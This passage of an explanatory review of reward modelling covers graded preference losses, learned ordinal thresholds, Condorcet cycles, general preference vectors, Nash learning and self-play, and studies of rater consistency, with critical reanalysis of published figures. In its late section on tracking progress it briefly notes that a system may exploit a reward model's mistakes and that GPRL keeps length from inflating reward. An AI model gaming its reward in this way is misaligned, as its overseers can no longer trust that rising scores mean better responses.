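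Wang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. It scored 91.5 with the ordinary loss, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. Sampling error on each score is roughly half a point, so this is modest evidence for weights. A model trained to predict separate helpfulness ratings for each response scored 93.0. Training that model further with the weighted loss raised the score to 93.7, which suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the raters' combined judgement still favoured one of them in 45.5 per cent of pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the weighted loss because of these results.

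Grades cost more to collect than plain choices. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reward model for role-playing chatbots, computes the margin without them. It uses the reward model as an ordinary language model and bases the margin on how much more probable the preferred response is than the other under that model. But this margin measures the model's confidence and adds no information from raters.

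### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the cumulative model to reward models and learn the thresholds along with the rewards. They call this the first principled framework for graded preferences in reward modelling. For comparisons in general, the idea goes back at least to Rao and Kupper.

They test two losses. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability that the cumulative model assigns to the rater's answer. The second, the *all-threshold loss*, adds a logistic penalty for each threshold, which is large if the difference in rewards lies on the wrong side of it. In the five-category example, where s is 1, an answer of "slightly better" gives a loss of 1.04 under either method. An answer of "much worse" gives 3.05 under the first and 6.04 under the second, because s is on the wrong side of three thresholds. As printed, the formula for the all-threshold loss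 gives a tie and the lowest positive grade the same target interval. If this is more than a misprint, it would put that loss at a disadvantage.

Thresholds and rewards can grow without limit unless something constrains their scale. With thresholds at 0.5 and 2 and a reward difference of 1, "slightly better" has a probability of 0.35. Multiplying the thresholds and the difference by 2 raises it to 0.61, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair lies in its correct interval, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. This is the same problem as with the undefeated winner, and a large network can usually fit its training data well enough to run into it. They therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The thresholds kept growing throughout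 training without the penalty but settled with it.

The thresholds can be symmetric around zero, so that "much better" starts as far above zero as "much worse" starts below it. This follows if swapping the two responses only reverses the rater's answer. Wang and colleagues' raters favoured the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent, which may be a slight bias towards the response they read last. Symmetric thresholds still did better in most of the tests, probably because there are fewer to learn.

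Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets. These are the average RewardBench scores, in per cent, for the three shortcuts and for mirrored thresholds with the first loss.

| Data | Base model | Margins | Weights | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
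| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

Learned thresholds beat all three shortcuts in three of the six rows, and in four of six cases on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. Their advantage is that they were never far behind the best method. They average 78.5 over the six rows, compared with 76.8 for weights, the best of the shortcuts. They are a good choice for a developer who can try only one method, but a developer who can try all four might find that any of them works best.

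Each score seems to come from a single training run, and another experiment in the paper gives an idea of how much runs vary. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved a share of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down by one grade and retrained the Llama model. It scored 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 with 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the labels moved, and 84.3 with clean labels. Extra errors can't be improving the model, so differences of two or three points may well be chance. The main comparison also omits the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so it can't show how much any of these methods gains from the grades.

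A cumulative model should also predict the grades. On 448 pairs held out from training, the Llama model predicted the exact grade, out of seven, 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time. Always answering "equal" would be exactly right about 22 per cent of the time and within one grade about 55 per cent, if these pairs have the same mix of grades as the whole dataset. The model has therefore learned a little about degree. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models they had already trained with the shortcuts. The best of these were exactly right 16.1 per cent of the time, and the one with margins came within one grade 48.7 per cent of the time. They conclude that thresholds and rewards have to be learned together. But these results are worse than always answering "equal", which suggests that something went wrong in fitting the thresholds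 after training. The thresholds were fitted on the same pairs that the reward models had trained on, where leads are usually larger than on new pairs.

HelpSteer2's raters could not choose "equal". Wang and colleagues took the three most similar ratings for each pair, averaged them and rounded, so two ratings of "slightly worse" and one of "slightly better" give zero, the value for "equal". They left these pairs out of their own training data, but Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept them, judging by the size of their dataset. In the cumulative model, the middle category means that the difference was too small for a rater to notice, but here it means that raters noticed differences and disagreed about them.

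#### Are the errors really smaller?

When a reward model puts two responses in the wrong order, its *error margin* is the amount by which it scores the worse response higher. On RewardBench, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.83, and some margins were as large as 20. The model with learned thresholds made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.50 and none above about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the fall in average margin as an 87 per cent reduction in the severity of errors.

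The two models' error counts can be compared directly, but their raw margins can't. Dividing every reward by eight would reduce the average margin by 87 per cent without changing a single ranking, and only one of the models had a penalty that kept its scale small. Bradley–Terry rewards can spread widely; one of Wang and colleagues' models gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.65. Dividing the margin of each error by the model's typical margin on the pairs it ranks correctly would make the comparison fairer.

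The original claim has some merit. A Bradley–Terry lead of 3.83 predicts that 98 per cent of people would prefer the response, so a model that is wrong by that much is badly overconfident. The overconfidence could come from ignoring the grades, but it could equally come from training for eight passes over the data without a penalty. *Llama 2* used one pass because longer training led to overfitting. Adding the same kind of restraint to training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would help separate the two explanations.

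### Grades as shares of the population

Liu and colleagues instead interpret a grade as a rater's estimate of what share of people would prefer the response. They propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would think so. They then use that number directly in the soft-label loss. They assume only that the estimates are right on average, as in Galton's report of 787 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. Individual guesses were far off, but the average was within a pound.

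Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A to B. If raters can answer only 1 for A or 0 for B, their answers have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If they can also answer 0.5, then 60 per cent could answer 1 and 40 per cent 0.5, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. Adding 0.25 and 0.75 can lower it to 0.01. The answers are closer to the true average overall, so a model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in terms of *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely a family of models can match random labels. Finer grades never increase this complexity, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee for new data.

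The preference labels in their experiments came from a large reward model, not from people. The researchers converted that model's preference probabilities into labels that met their assumption by construction. A reward model with 1 billion parameters got 76.7 per cent of RewardBench right when trained on plain two-way answers, 80.2 with three levels, 81.0 with five levels and 81.9 with the exact probabilities. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the results were 82.4, 85.8, 85.8 and 87.0. For both models, most of the gain came from adding a middle option.

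A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. As the share rose from zero to three quarters, accuracy on RewardBench changed little and in no clear direction, but the predicted probabilities improved a lot. A model evidently learns from ties when not to be confident. A model trained only on ties learned nothing useful.

Raters may not answer as the theory requires, because a rater knows how strongly she prefers a response but would have to guess how many others agree. In the spelling case, everyone may say "slightly better", which is converted to a soft label of 75 per cent when the true share is 99 per cent. With the medical advice, people on both sides may say "much better", and then the grades reduce the noise very little. Liu and colleagues' instruction could help by telling raters which of the two meanings to use, but it would also change their task from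 saying what they think to predicting what the public thinks.

### A range of ratings for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the reward model, rather than the rater, assign the grades, so training needs only plain comparisons. The model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn independently for B. For example, if A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a 4, while B always gets a 5, A wins 60 per cent of the time. When a developer needs a single reward, the model outputs the average rating, which in this example is 5.8 for A and 5 for B.

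Because the ratings can have two peaks, the model could represent a response that some people love and others hate, but comparisons alone don't guarantee that the peaks correspond to real groups of people. A response can also win most of its comparisons with another and still have a lower average rating. In the earlier example of three documents whose grades produced a cycle, A beat B 60 per cent of the time, but A's average grade was 3 and B's was 3.2.

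The same paper adds an optional label of good, normal or bad for each response, which directs the response's ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. These labels give information about absolute quality, which even graded comparisons lack.

Replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss in a 32-billion-parameter model lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. On a role-playing test, the new model averaged 64.3, Bradley–Terry 63.5, and Bradley–Terry with margins 64.2. The quality labels raised the new model's average to 65.4. With general comparisons added to the training data, the new model averaged 68.1 without the quality labels and 70.2 with them, while Bradley–Terry averaged 66.3 without margins and 67.9 with them. Most of the new model's advantage over Bradley–Terry with margins therefore came from the quality labels.

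### When "slightly" means different things

Every method that learns from graded comparisons with one set of thresholds, margins or weights for all raters assumes that they use grades such as "much better" in the same way. Answers that give only the preferred option don't need this assumption, because two raters who both prefer A give the same answer even if one of them would call every preference "much better".

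HelpSteer2's raters seem to have differed considerably. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement on both direction and degree with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that counts large disagreements more heavily. It was 0.49 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.84 when they kept only the three most similar answers per pair and dropped pairs whose answers were still far apart, but selecting similar answers necessarily raises agreement.

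The experiment with moved labels doesn't settle whether such differences do harm. A coin toss decided which way each label moved, so the errors cancelled out over many pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues present the experiment as a model of raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but a rater who always says "much" where others say "slightly" makes errors that don't cancel out.

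Giving each rater separate thresholds would relax the assumption. The formula becomes σ(ζ_jk − s), where j is the rater. Suppose one rater says "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 1, and another only when it exceeds 4. At a true difference of 1, the first says it half the time and the second 5 per cent of the time. A model with shared thresholds would estimate a larger difference for the first rater's pairs. Separate thresholds let the model explain both raters' answers with the same difference. A version with fewer parameters gives each rater a single number that scales the common thresholds.

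Fitting separate thresholds for each rater requires a dataset that records who gave each answer, and raters have to judge some of the same pairs. Otherwise, a rater may say "much better" often because she was shown pairs with larger differences. Averaging the answers before training, as in HelpSteer2, loses each rater's individual answers. Separate thresholds also rely on each rater using the words consistently over time. Even with shared pairs, the answers don't show whether a rater who says "much better" more often than the others uses the term more freely or cares more about the difference. If she cares more, correcting her thresholds would remove the information that the grades were meant to preserve.

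## Preferences that no single score can represent

Bradley–Terry models, support-vector ranking and ordinal regression all give each output a score. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, described a case in which no set of scores can match the majority's preferences. Suppose three people rank three summaries. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

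No three scores can agree with all three majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A different link function doesn't help, since the cycle violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The cycle isn't noise either, because nobody has made a mistake.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. If no pair is tied and the majorities contain no cycle, some set of scores puts every pair in the order the majority prefers. To rule out cycles, it is enough to check every set of three responses, because a longer cycle always includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If most people prefer C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle,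 and if most prefer A to C, then A, C and D do.

Even when suitable scores exist, the Bradley–Terry model may not find them. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer A to B, 51 per cent prefer A to C, and 99 per cent prefer B to C. A beats both B and C, but B wins more comparisons in total if raters see each pair equally often, so B gets the highest score. If raters had never seen C, A would have scored highest, even though the share of people who prefer A to B is the same in both cases. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, object to this dependence on which responses are in the data.

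### Learning the preference itself

Munos and colleagues therefore learn that share directly. Their *preference function*, P(y over y′), takes two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The only requirement is that P(y over y′) and P(y′ over y) add up to 1. For Condorcet's three summaries, the function returns 2/3 for A over B, B over C and C over A, and 1/3 for each reverse comparison.

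The simplest way to build a model that compares two responses directly is to show a language model both and train it to output 1 or 2. Its answer may change when the responses swap places, even if developers shuffle the order during training. This method is also slow, because the model has to judge every pair. RankNet avoided this by scoring one document at a time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a *general preference model*, which gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the smallest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that people prefer A to B are

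a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, which makes the product *antisymmetric*, so the order of presentation can't matter. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The model can represent Condorcet's cycle by placing the summaries evenly around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5), or 0.87. It also gives 0.87 for B against C and for C against A. The logistic function turns these log-odds into a probability of 70 per cent, or two thirds if they are first multiplied by 0.8. The full model gives each response several such pairs of numbers, weights the result from each pair according to the prompt, and adds the weighted results. With long enough vectors, it can represent any table of pairwise preferences, and it still processes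 each response only once.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four artificial datasets in which preferences between qualities of a response form a cycle, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. The model predicted every new comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50 and 63 per cent right. No ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63 per cent is close to the best a single score can do, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The test shows that the model can learn a cycle built into the data, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain one.

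On the ordinary comparisons in RewardBench, using vectors instead of a single score raised accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. Each test pairs a better response with a worse one, so there are no cycles that a single score would fail to represent. The gain probably has another cause, such as vectors being easier to train.

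Vectors can also make a simple hierarchy harder to represent. Suppose a fourth summary, D, beats all three summaries in the cycle. With two numbers per response, D can only beat responses in the half-circle ahead of it, and responses that all lie in one half-circle can't form a cycle. Longer vectors can represent some of these cases, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed length, some cycle can't be represented together with a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score to the vector, so that D only needs a high score to beat all three.

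Their approach relies on a theorem that any such preference splits into a difference of scores and a purely cyclic part. Suppose 36 per cent of people rank the summaries ABC, 32 per cent BCA and 32 per cent CAB. Then 68 per cent prefer A to B, 68 per cent prefer B to C, and 64 per cent prefer C to A. Splitting the log-odds gives A, B and C scores of 0.06, 0 and −0.06, plus a cyclic part of 0.69 on every pair, so the scores capture almost none of these preferences.

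### A mixture that no rival can beat

When every response loses to another, there is no best response. Munos and colleagues instead look for the best *policy*, a rule for how often the system gives each response. The best policy is one that no rival beats more than half the time when both answer the same prompt and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. If two systems both use it, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*.

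In Condorcet's example, a system that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to a rival that always answers C. Alternating between A and B is better, but a rival that always answers A still wins 58 per cent of the time. If the system gives each of the three summaries a third of the time, any answer a rival gives is equally likely to be compared with itself, the summary it usually beats and the summary it usually loses to. The rival therefore wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or exactly half, of the time.

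The equilibrium can be a single response even when some responses form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the votes, so the equilibrium is to always give the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a mixture only if no response beats all the others.

With the 36, 32 and 32 per cent groups, the equilibrium gives A 36 per cent of the time, B 28 per cent and C 36 per cent. A fitted Bradley–Terry score puts A narrowly ahead, so a system that maximizes the score always answers A, although 64 per cent of people prefer C to A. If the CAB group becomes the largest, that system switches to always answering C, while no share in the equilibrium changes by more than 8 percentage points. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population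 better.

The contrast is weaker in practice because training usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. If the starting model gives the three summaries equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, maximizing the score minus the penalty produces a model that gives A 52 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 18 per cent.

### Nash learning and self-play

A language model can produce too many responses to list in a table, so it has to find the equilibrium through training. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, the model writes one response and an opponent writes another. The model's reward is the probability, according to the preference function, that a person would prefer its response.

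A model trained only against itself may cycle between answers. If it mostly answers A, training shifts it towards C, which beats A, then towards B, which beats C, and then back to A. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the model against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the current model itself then approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, so developers don't have to store and average earlier versions, which would take a lot of memory.

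Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries, with a larger language model as the judge. The best Nash-MD model beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback 59.8 per cent of the time. Against the same model, one trained by pure self-play won 48.9 per cent of the time, and one trained solely against the starting model won 14.8 per cent. The choice of training opponent therefore made more difference than dropping the single score. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their method is superior, partly because the two approaches used different learned models of preference.

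*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced *self-play preference optimization*, which needs no separate opponent. The system produces several outputs, a judge compares them, and each output's reward is its share of wins. Over training, the average of all versions of the system approaches the equilibrium, but the last version may not. In one simulation, a walking robot's runs were judged by the direction from its starting point to where it stopped. Each direction lost to those in the eighth of a circle ahead of it, and the robot kept sweeping round in full circles.

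When the pooled preferences of three simulated groups of raters formed a cycle, self-play found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while the system trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option. When a true reward existed, self-play learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. However, when the researchers flipped some answers at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks. It had no reward model to average out such errors.

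### Results with language models

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by repeated self-play, using either scores or vectors to represent preferences. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares its responses with those of GPT-4-turbo. Training with vectors gave a higher win rate in every setting, but also longer responses. After the final round, the length-adjusted win rate was lower with vectors in all four settings.

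Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results with the same kind of vectors. Their method, GPRL, treats each of three pairs of numbers in a vector as a dimension of quality. It compares eight responses to a prompt on each dimension, then puts the three results on a common scale before combining them. This makes it harder for the system to get a high reward by improving on one dimension, such as length, at the expense of the others. The table shows results for the same starting model with 8-billion-parameter preference models. GPO is Zhang and colleagues' self-play method, and GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

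| Training method | Preference model | Win rate (%) | Adjusted for length (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Score | 38.56 | 40.37 | 1,969 |
| GPO | Vectors | 41.54 | 38.98 | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Score | 40.51 | 41.92 | 1,893 |
| GPRL | Vectors | 48.33 | **56.51** | 1,600 |

GPRL scores almost 15 points higher than GRPO after adjusting for length. A plausible explanation is that GPRL scales the dimensions separately, and a developer could try something similar with several ordinary scores. Its ability to represent cycles is unlikely to be the reason, since vectors did worse than a single score under GPO.

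Huang and colleagues report that their combination of score and vector improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.23 points with a 2-billion-parameter model. They single out that benchmark's test of ties as a success, although a score alone can represent ties. They then trained a language model by self-play, starting with the score and adding the cyclic part later. Its best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.75 per cent, higher than their self-play baselines that used only a score or only vectors.

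### What dropping the score costs

A cycle involves three comparisons among responses to one prompt. The usual training set for a reward model includes each response only once, so it can't contain a cycle. A preference function trained on such data has to infer cycles from comparisons of similar responses, and the data provides no way to check them. Training with a preference function also takes more computation, because the system must generate at least two responses to every prompt before it can reward either.

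Developers also lose the simplest sign of progress, an average score that normally rises during training. A system's win rate against itself can't replace it because that rate is always one half. Developers can compare the system with saved earlier versions, but in a cycle the newest version may beat a recent one and lose to an older one. Umer and colleagues instead track how much of the variation between responses comes from each dimension. If one dimension's share grows too large, their program reduces its weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This can reveal that training favors one dimension too much, but not whether the responses are getting better. Umer and colleagues point out that a rising score can't guarantee better responses either, because the system may be exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

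In Condorcet's example, always answering A gives one person their first choice, another their second and another their third. Picking an answer at random, each with probability one third, gives everyone their first, second and third choices equally often, which is fairer but no better on average. Randomizing also means that the same question can get different answers on different days, which is fine for a poem but worrying for medical advice.

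### How many cycles would justify the cost?

Defenders of a single score can accept Condorcet's result and still argue that the score is a useful summary if cycles are rare or close to ties. Munos and colleagues' own results give this argument some support. When they compared 14 models with each other, one beat all the rest. There were cycles among the others, but in the one formed by the ordinary reward-trained model, the self-play model and an averaged model, the win rates were only 51.1, 51.2 and 51.0 per cent. These figures average an AI judge's preferences over many prompts, so they could hide cycles with wider margins on individual prompts.

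Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are common. They randomly drew the share of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that, for any fixed number of raters, three or more, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

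The theorem is weaker evidence than it seems, because it assumes that raters' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Across a whole population of such raters, pairwise preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a score would represent them exactly. The cycles appear because the majority in a small panel often differs from the majority in the population when two responses are nearly equal. Adding raters would remove the cycles, except among responses that are exactly tied.

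A developer mainly needs to know how often the best responses to a prompt form a cycle, since cycles among bad responses hardly affect what the system produces. Suppose the best responses form a cycle on 6 per cent of prompts, with each response preferred to the next by a two-thirds majority, and the system always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A rival that knew those answers could win two thirds of the time on these prompts and half the time on the others, or 51 per cent overall. To win 55 per cent overall, the rival would need such cycles on 30 per cent of prompts, or on every prompt if the majorities were only 55 per cent.

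Cycles on a few per cent of prompts would therefore not justify giving up the score, but stable, lopsided cycles on about a third of prompts would. Measuring how often cycles occur would take relatively little data. A two-thirds majority is two standard errors away from an even split after about 36 independent answers per pair, so comparing three top responses in pairs for each of 300 prompts would take 32,400 answers. That is less than a thousandth of the 40 million comparisons collected for Skywork-Reward-V2.

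## Does one rater answer consistently?

Condorcet's three people each had a clear ranking, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. A single rater can also be inconsistent, either by changing her answer when she sees the same pair again or by giving answers that don't fit any ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that either can happen without the other. A judge who draws a new random ranking every day gives answers that fit a ranking each day but can change from one day to the next, while a judge who follows a fixed cycle gives the same answers every day, though no ranking fits them.

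Psychologists have argued about cycles in people's preferences for more than fifty years, mostly using choices between gambles. Studies of people judging AI outputs are recent and small, and they mainly test whether answers change.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles on purpose. He used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
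|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning only as shaded parts of a circle. Two neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, so he expected people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected them to choose e. Someone who chooses this way prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. The rater who formed a cycle by weighing accuracy and brevity used the same kind of rule.

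Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most inclined to choose in this way. Each of them then chose between every pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern too regularly for it to look like carelessness. Because of the screening, the experiment can't show how common such people are. The evidence that they exist also became weaker in 1985, when Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. With a suitable test, only one student's cycle was clearly more than chance.

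### One person with several rankings

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that even a real majority cycle in one person's repeated choices doesn't prove that her preferences are intransitive, because she may have a clear ranking at every moment but change it over time. Suppose a rater holds each of the three Condorcet voters' rankings a third of the time. She then picks A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three, the same majorities as among the voters.

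A mixture of rankings can't produce every set of rates. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three rates can't add up to more than 2. The rates of the rater above add up to exactly 2. If each rate were 75 per cent, the total would be 2.25, and no mixture of rankings could produce it. The same limit applies to "B over A", "C over B" and "A over C". If the three rates were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a third of the draws would break one of these limits, and a quarter would violate weak stochastic transitivity.

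Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and reviewed more than 20 other studies of people or animals. They found that much of the data fitted preferences that vary but are always transitive. However, 20 answers per pair are too few to be confident about one person. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 75 per cent of the time. Those rates add up to 2.25, and varying transitive preferences allow at most 2. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error of the total is about 0.17, so this person would be only about one and a half standard errors above the limit.

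They argue that the person is rational, but a single score fits the rater with three rankings no better than it fits Condorcet's voters. A developer who trains a reward model on her answers has the same problem as one who trains it on the answers of a rater who follows a circular rule.

Michael Birnbaum replied in the same year that choice rates leave out how a person's answers fit together on a given day. Someone who follows a cycle on half of all days and its reverse on the other half picks each option in a pair half the time. Her rates add up to 1.5, so she passes the test, although her preferences are not transitive on any day. Birnbaum proposed asking each question at least twice in a session. If a person's true preferences stay the same during the session, changes in her answers show how often she makes errors. The researcher can then check whether the whole pattern of answers recurs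 more often than errors would allow.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) applied this approach to gambles in *Testing Transitivity of Preferences in Individuals Using Linked Designs* and found that very few people had systematic cycles. Only one of 136 people had cycles consistent with a rule like Tversky's in two related sets of gambles. Most people's repeated answers were not independent, although both Regenwetter's test and the likelihood function used to train reward models assume that they are. Regenwetter's group has disputed Birnbaum's tests of independence.

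Cycles may be more common with other options. In *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna used sets of three lotteries built like the three documents whose grades produced a cycle, and reported frequent cycles in the direction they had predicted. The laboratory evidence therefore suggests that stable cycles are rare unless an experimenter designs the options to produce them, and sometimes rare even then. Nobody designs chat responses to produce cycles, but the responses differ in many respects at once, just as Tversky's gambles differed in two.

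### How many cycles come from mistakes alone

Tversky repeated each pair 20 times, but most datasets of raters' choices contain only one answer per pair. In such data, even a rater with a perfectly firm ranking produces some cycles by mistake.

Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C, and independently gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time she compares a pair. Her answers to the three pairs form a cycle if she gets only the A–C pair wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)², or only that pair right, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). The sum is ε(1 − ε). If she answers the same question twice, her two answers differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Under these assumptions, mistakes alone should produce a cycle among three pairs half as often as they produce a changed answer to a repeated question.

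| Wrong answers | Changed answers on a repeat | Cycles among three items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The first row matches the assumption by Christiano and colleagues that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers happen to be right, so 5 per cent of all answers are wrong. In the last row, the rater answers every question at random, which produces cycles 25 per cent of the time, the most that random error can produce in this model. A cycle rate of 10 or 15 per cent is therefore substantial, at about half the rate for purely random answers.

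The rule of one half is only approximate when some pairs are harder than others. The summaries with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 produce cycles 18 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts changed answers on 40 per cent of repeats for these summaries, so cycles are slightly less than half as common as changed answers. If A and C are so different that nobody confuses them, mistakes produce far fewer cycles than the table shows.

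One mistake can also produce several cycles. Suppose a rater compares all 10 pairs of five items and follows her ranking except that she picks the worst item over the best. Each of the three items in between now forms a cycle with those two, so 3 of the 10 possible sets of three are circular. Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency*, which Pokharel and colleagues use for AI judges, is 1 minus the number of circular sets divided by the maximum possible. With five items, at most 5 sets can be circular, so a single wrong answer lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.4. Treating the circular sets as independent evidence would badly overstate how inconsistent she was.

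Researchers have directly counted cycles in human judgements for document retrieval. In *Here or There* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and colleagues had assessors choose which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and reported that over 99 per cent of the sets of three documents were transitive. If all pairs were equally hard, that would mean mistakes on at most about 1 per cent of choices. But relevance to a query is a fairly definite attribute, while a rater who judges chat responses has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else.

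### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people give the same answer when they compare the same AI responses again. In the main study, 87 participants judged pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For one response in each pair, the language model had access to notes about the participant's life and preferences. Participants rated one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or rated the two "about the same".

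Ten of the raters repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 comparisons (68 per cent). The figure was 74 per cent (34 of 46) when their first answer had been "much better" and 59 per cent (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better".

The researchers conclude that "slightly better" answers are less consistent, which is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. Even if all the answers were independent, a 15-point difference between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in six, and the answers come from only ten people. The share for "slightly better" could be anywhere from 41 to 74 per cent. The 24 failures to repeat also include cases where a participant moved to "about the same", a milder change than reversing the choice. Some participants may also have had good reasons to change,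 such as no longer needing the answer.

If ties are ignored, a rater who gives the same answer twice 74 per cent of the time would pick her usual choice about 85 per cent of the time. With 59 per cent agreement, she would pick it about 71 per cent of the time. If the pattern is real, "slightly better" would therefore go with a smaller gap in score, as the noisy-score view and the cumulative model both predict. Those answers would be weaker evidence but not worthless. The researchers nevertheless dropped 382 "slightly better" answers and trained and tested their reward model on 291 "much better" ones.

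If every change had been a reversal, unstable answers alone would produce cycles in 16 per cent of sets of three, according to the table above. A developer who found cycles at that rate would have no reason to think that these participants' preferences were circular.

### Forty-four changed ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers don't express a preference at all. They draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. He used the term *non-attitudes* for answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. Other answers may reflect a *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

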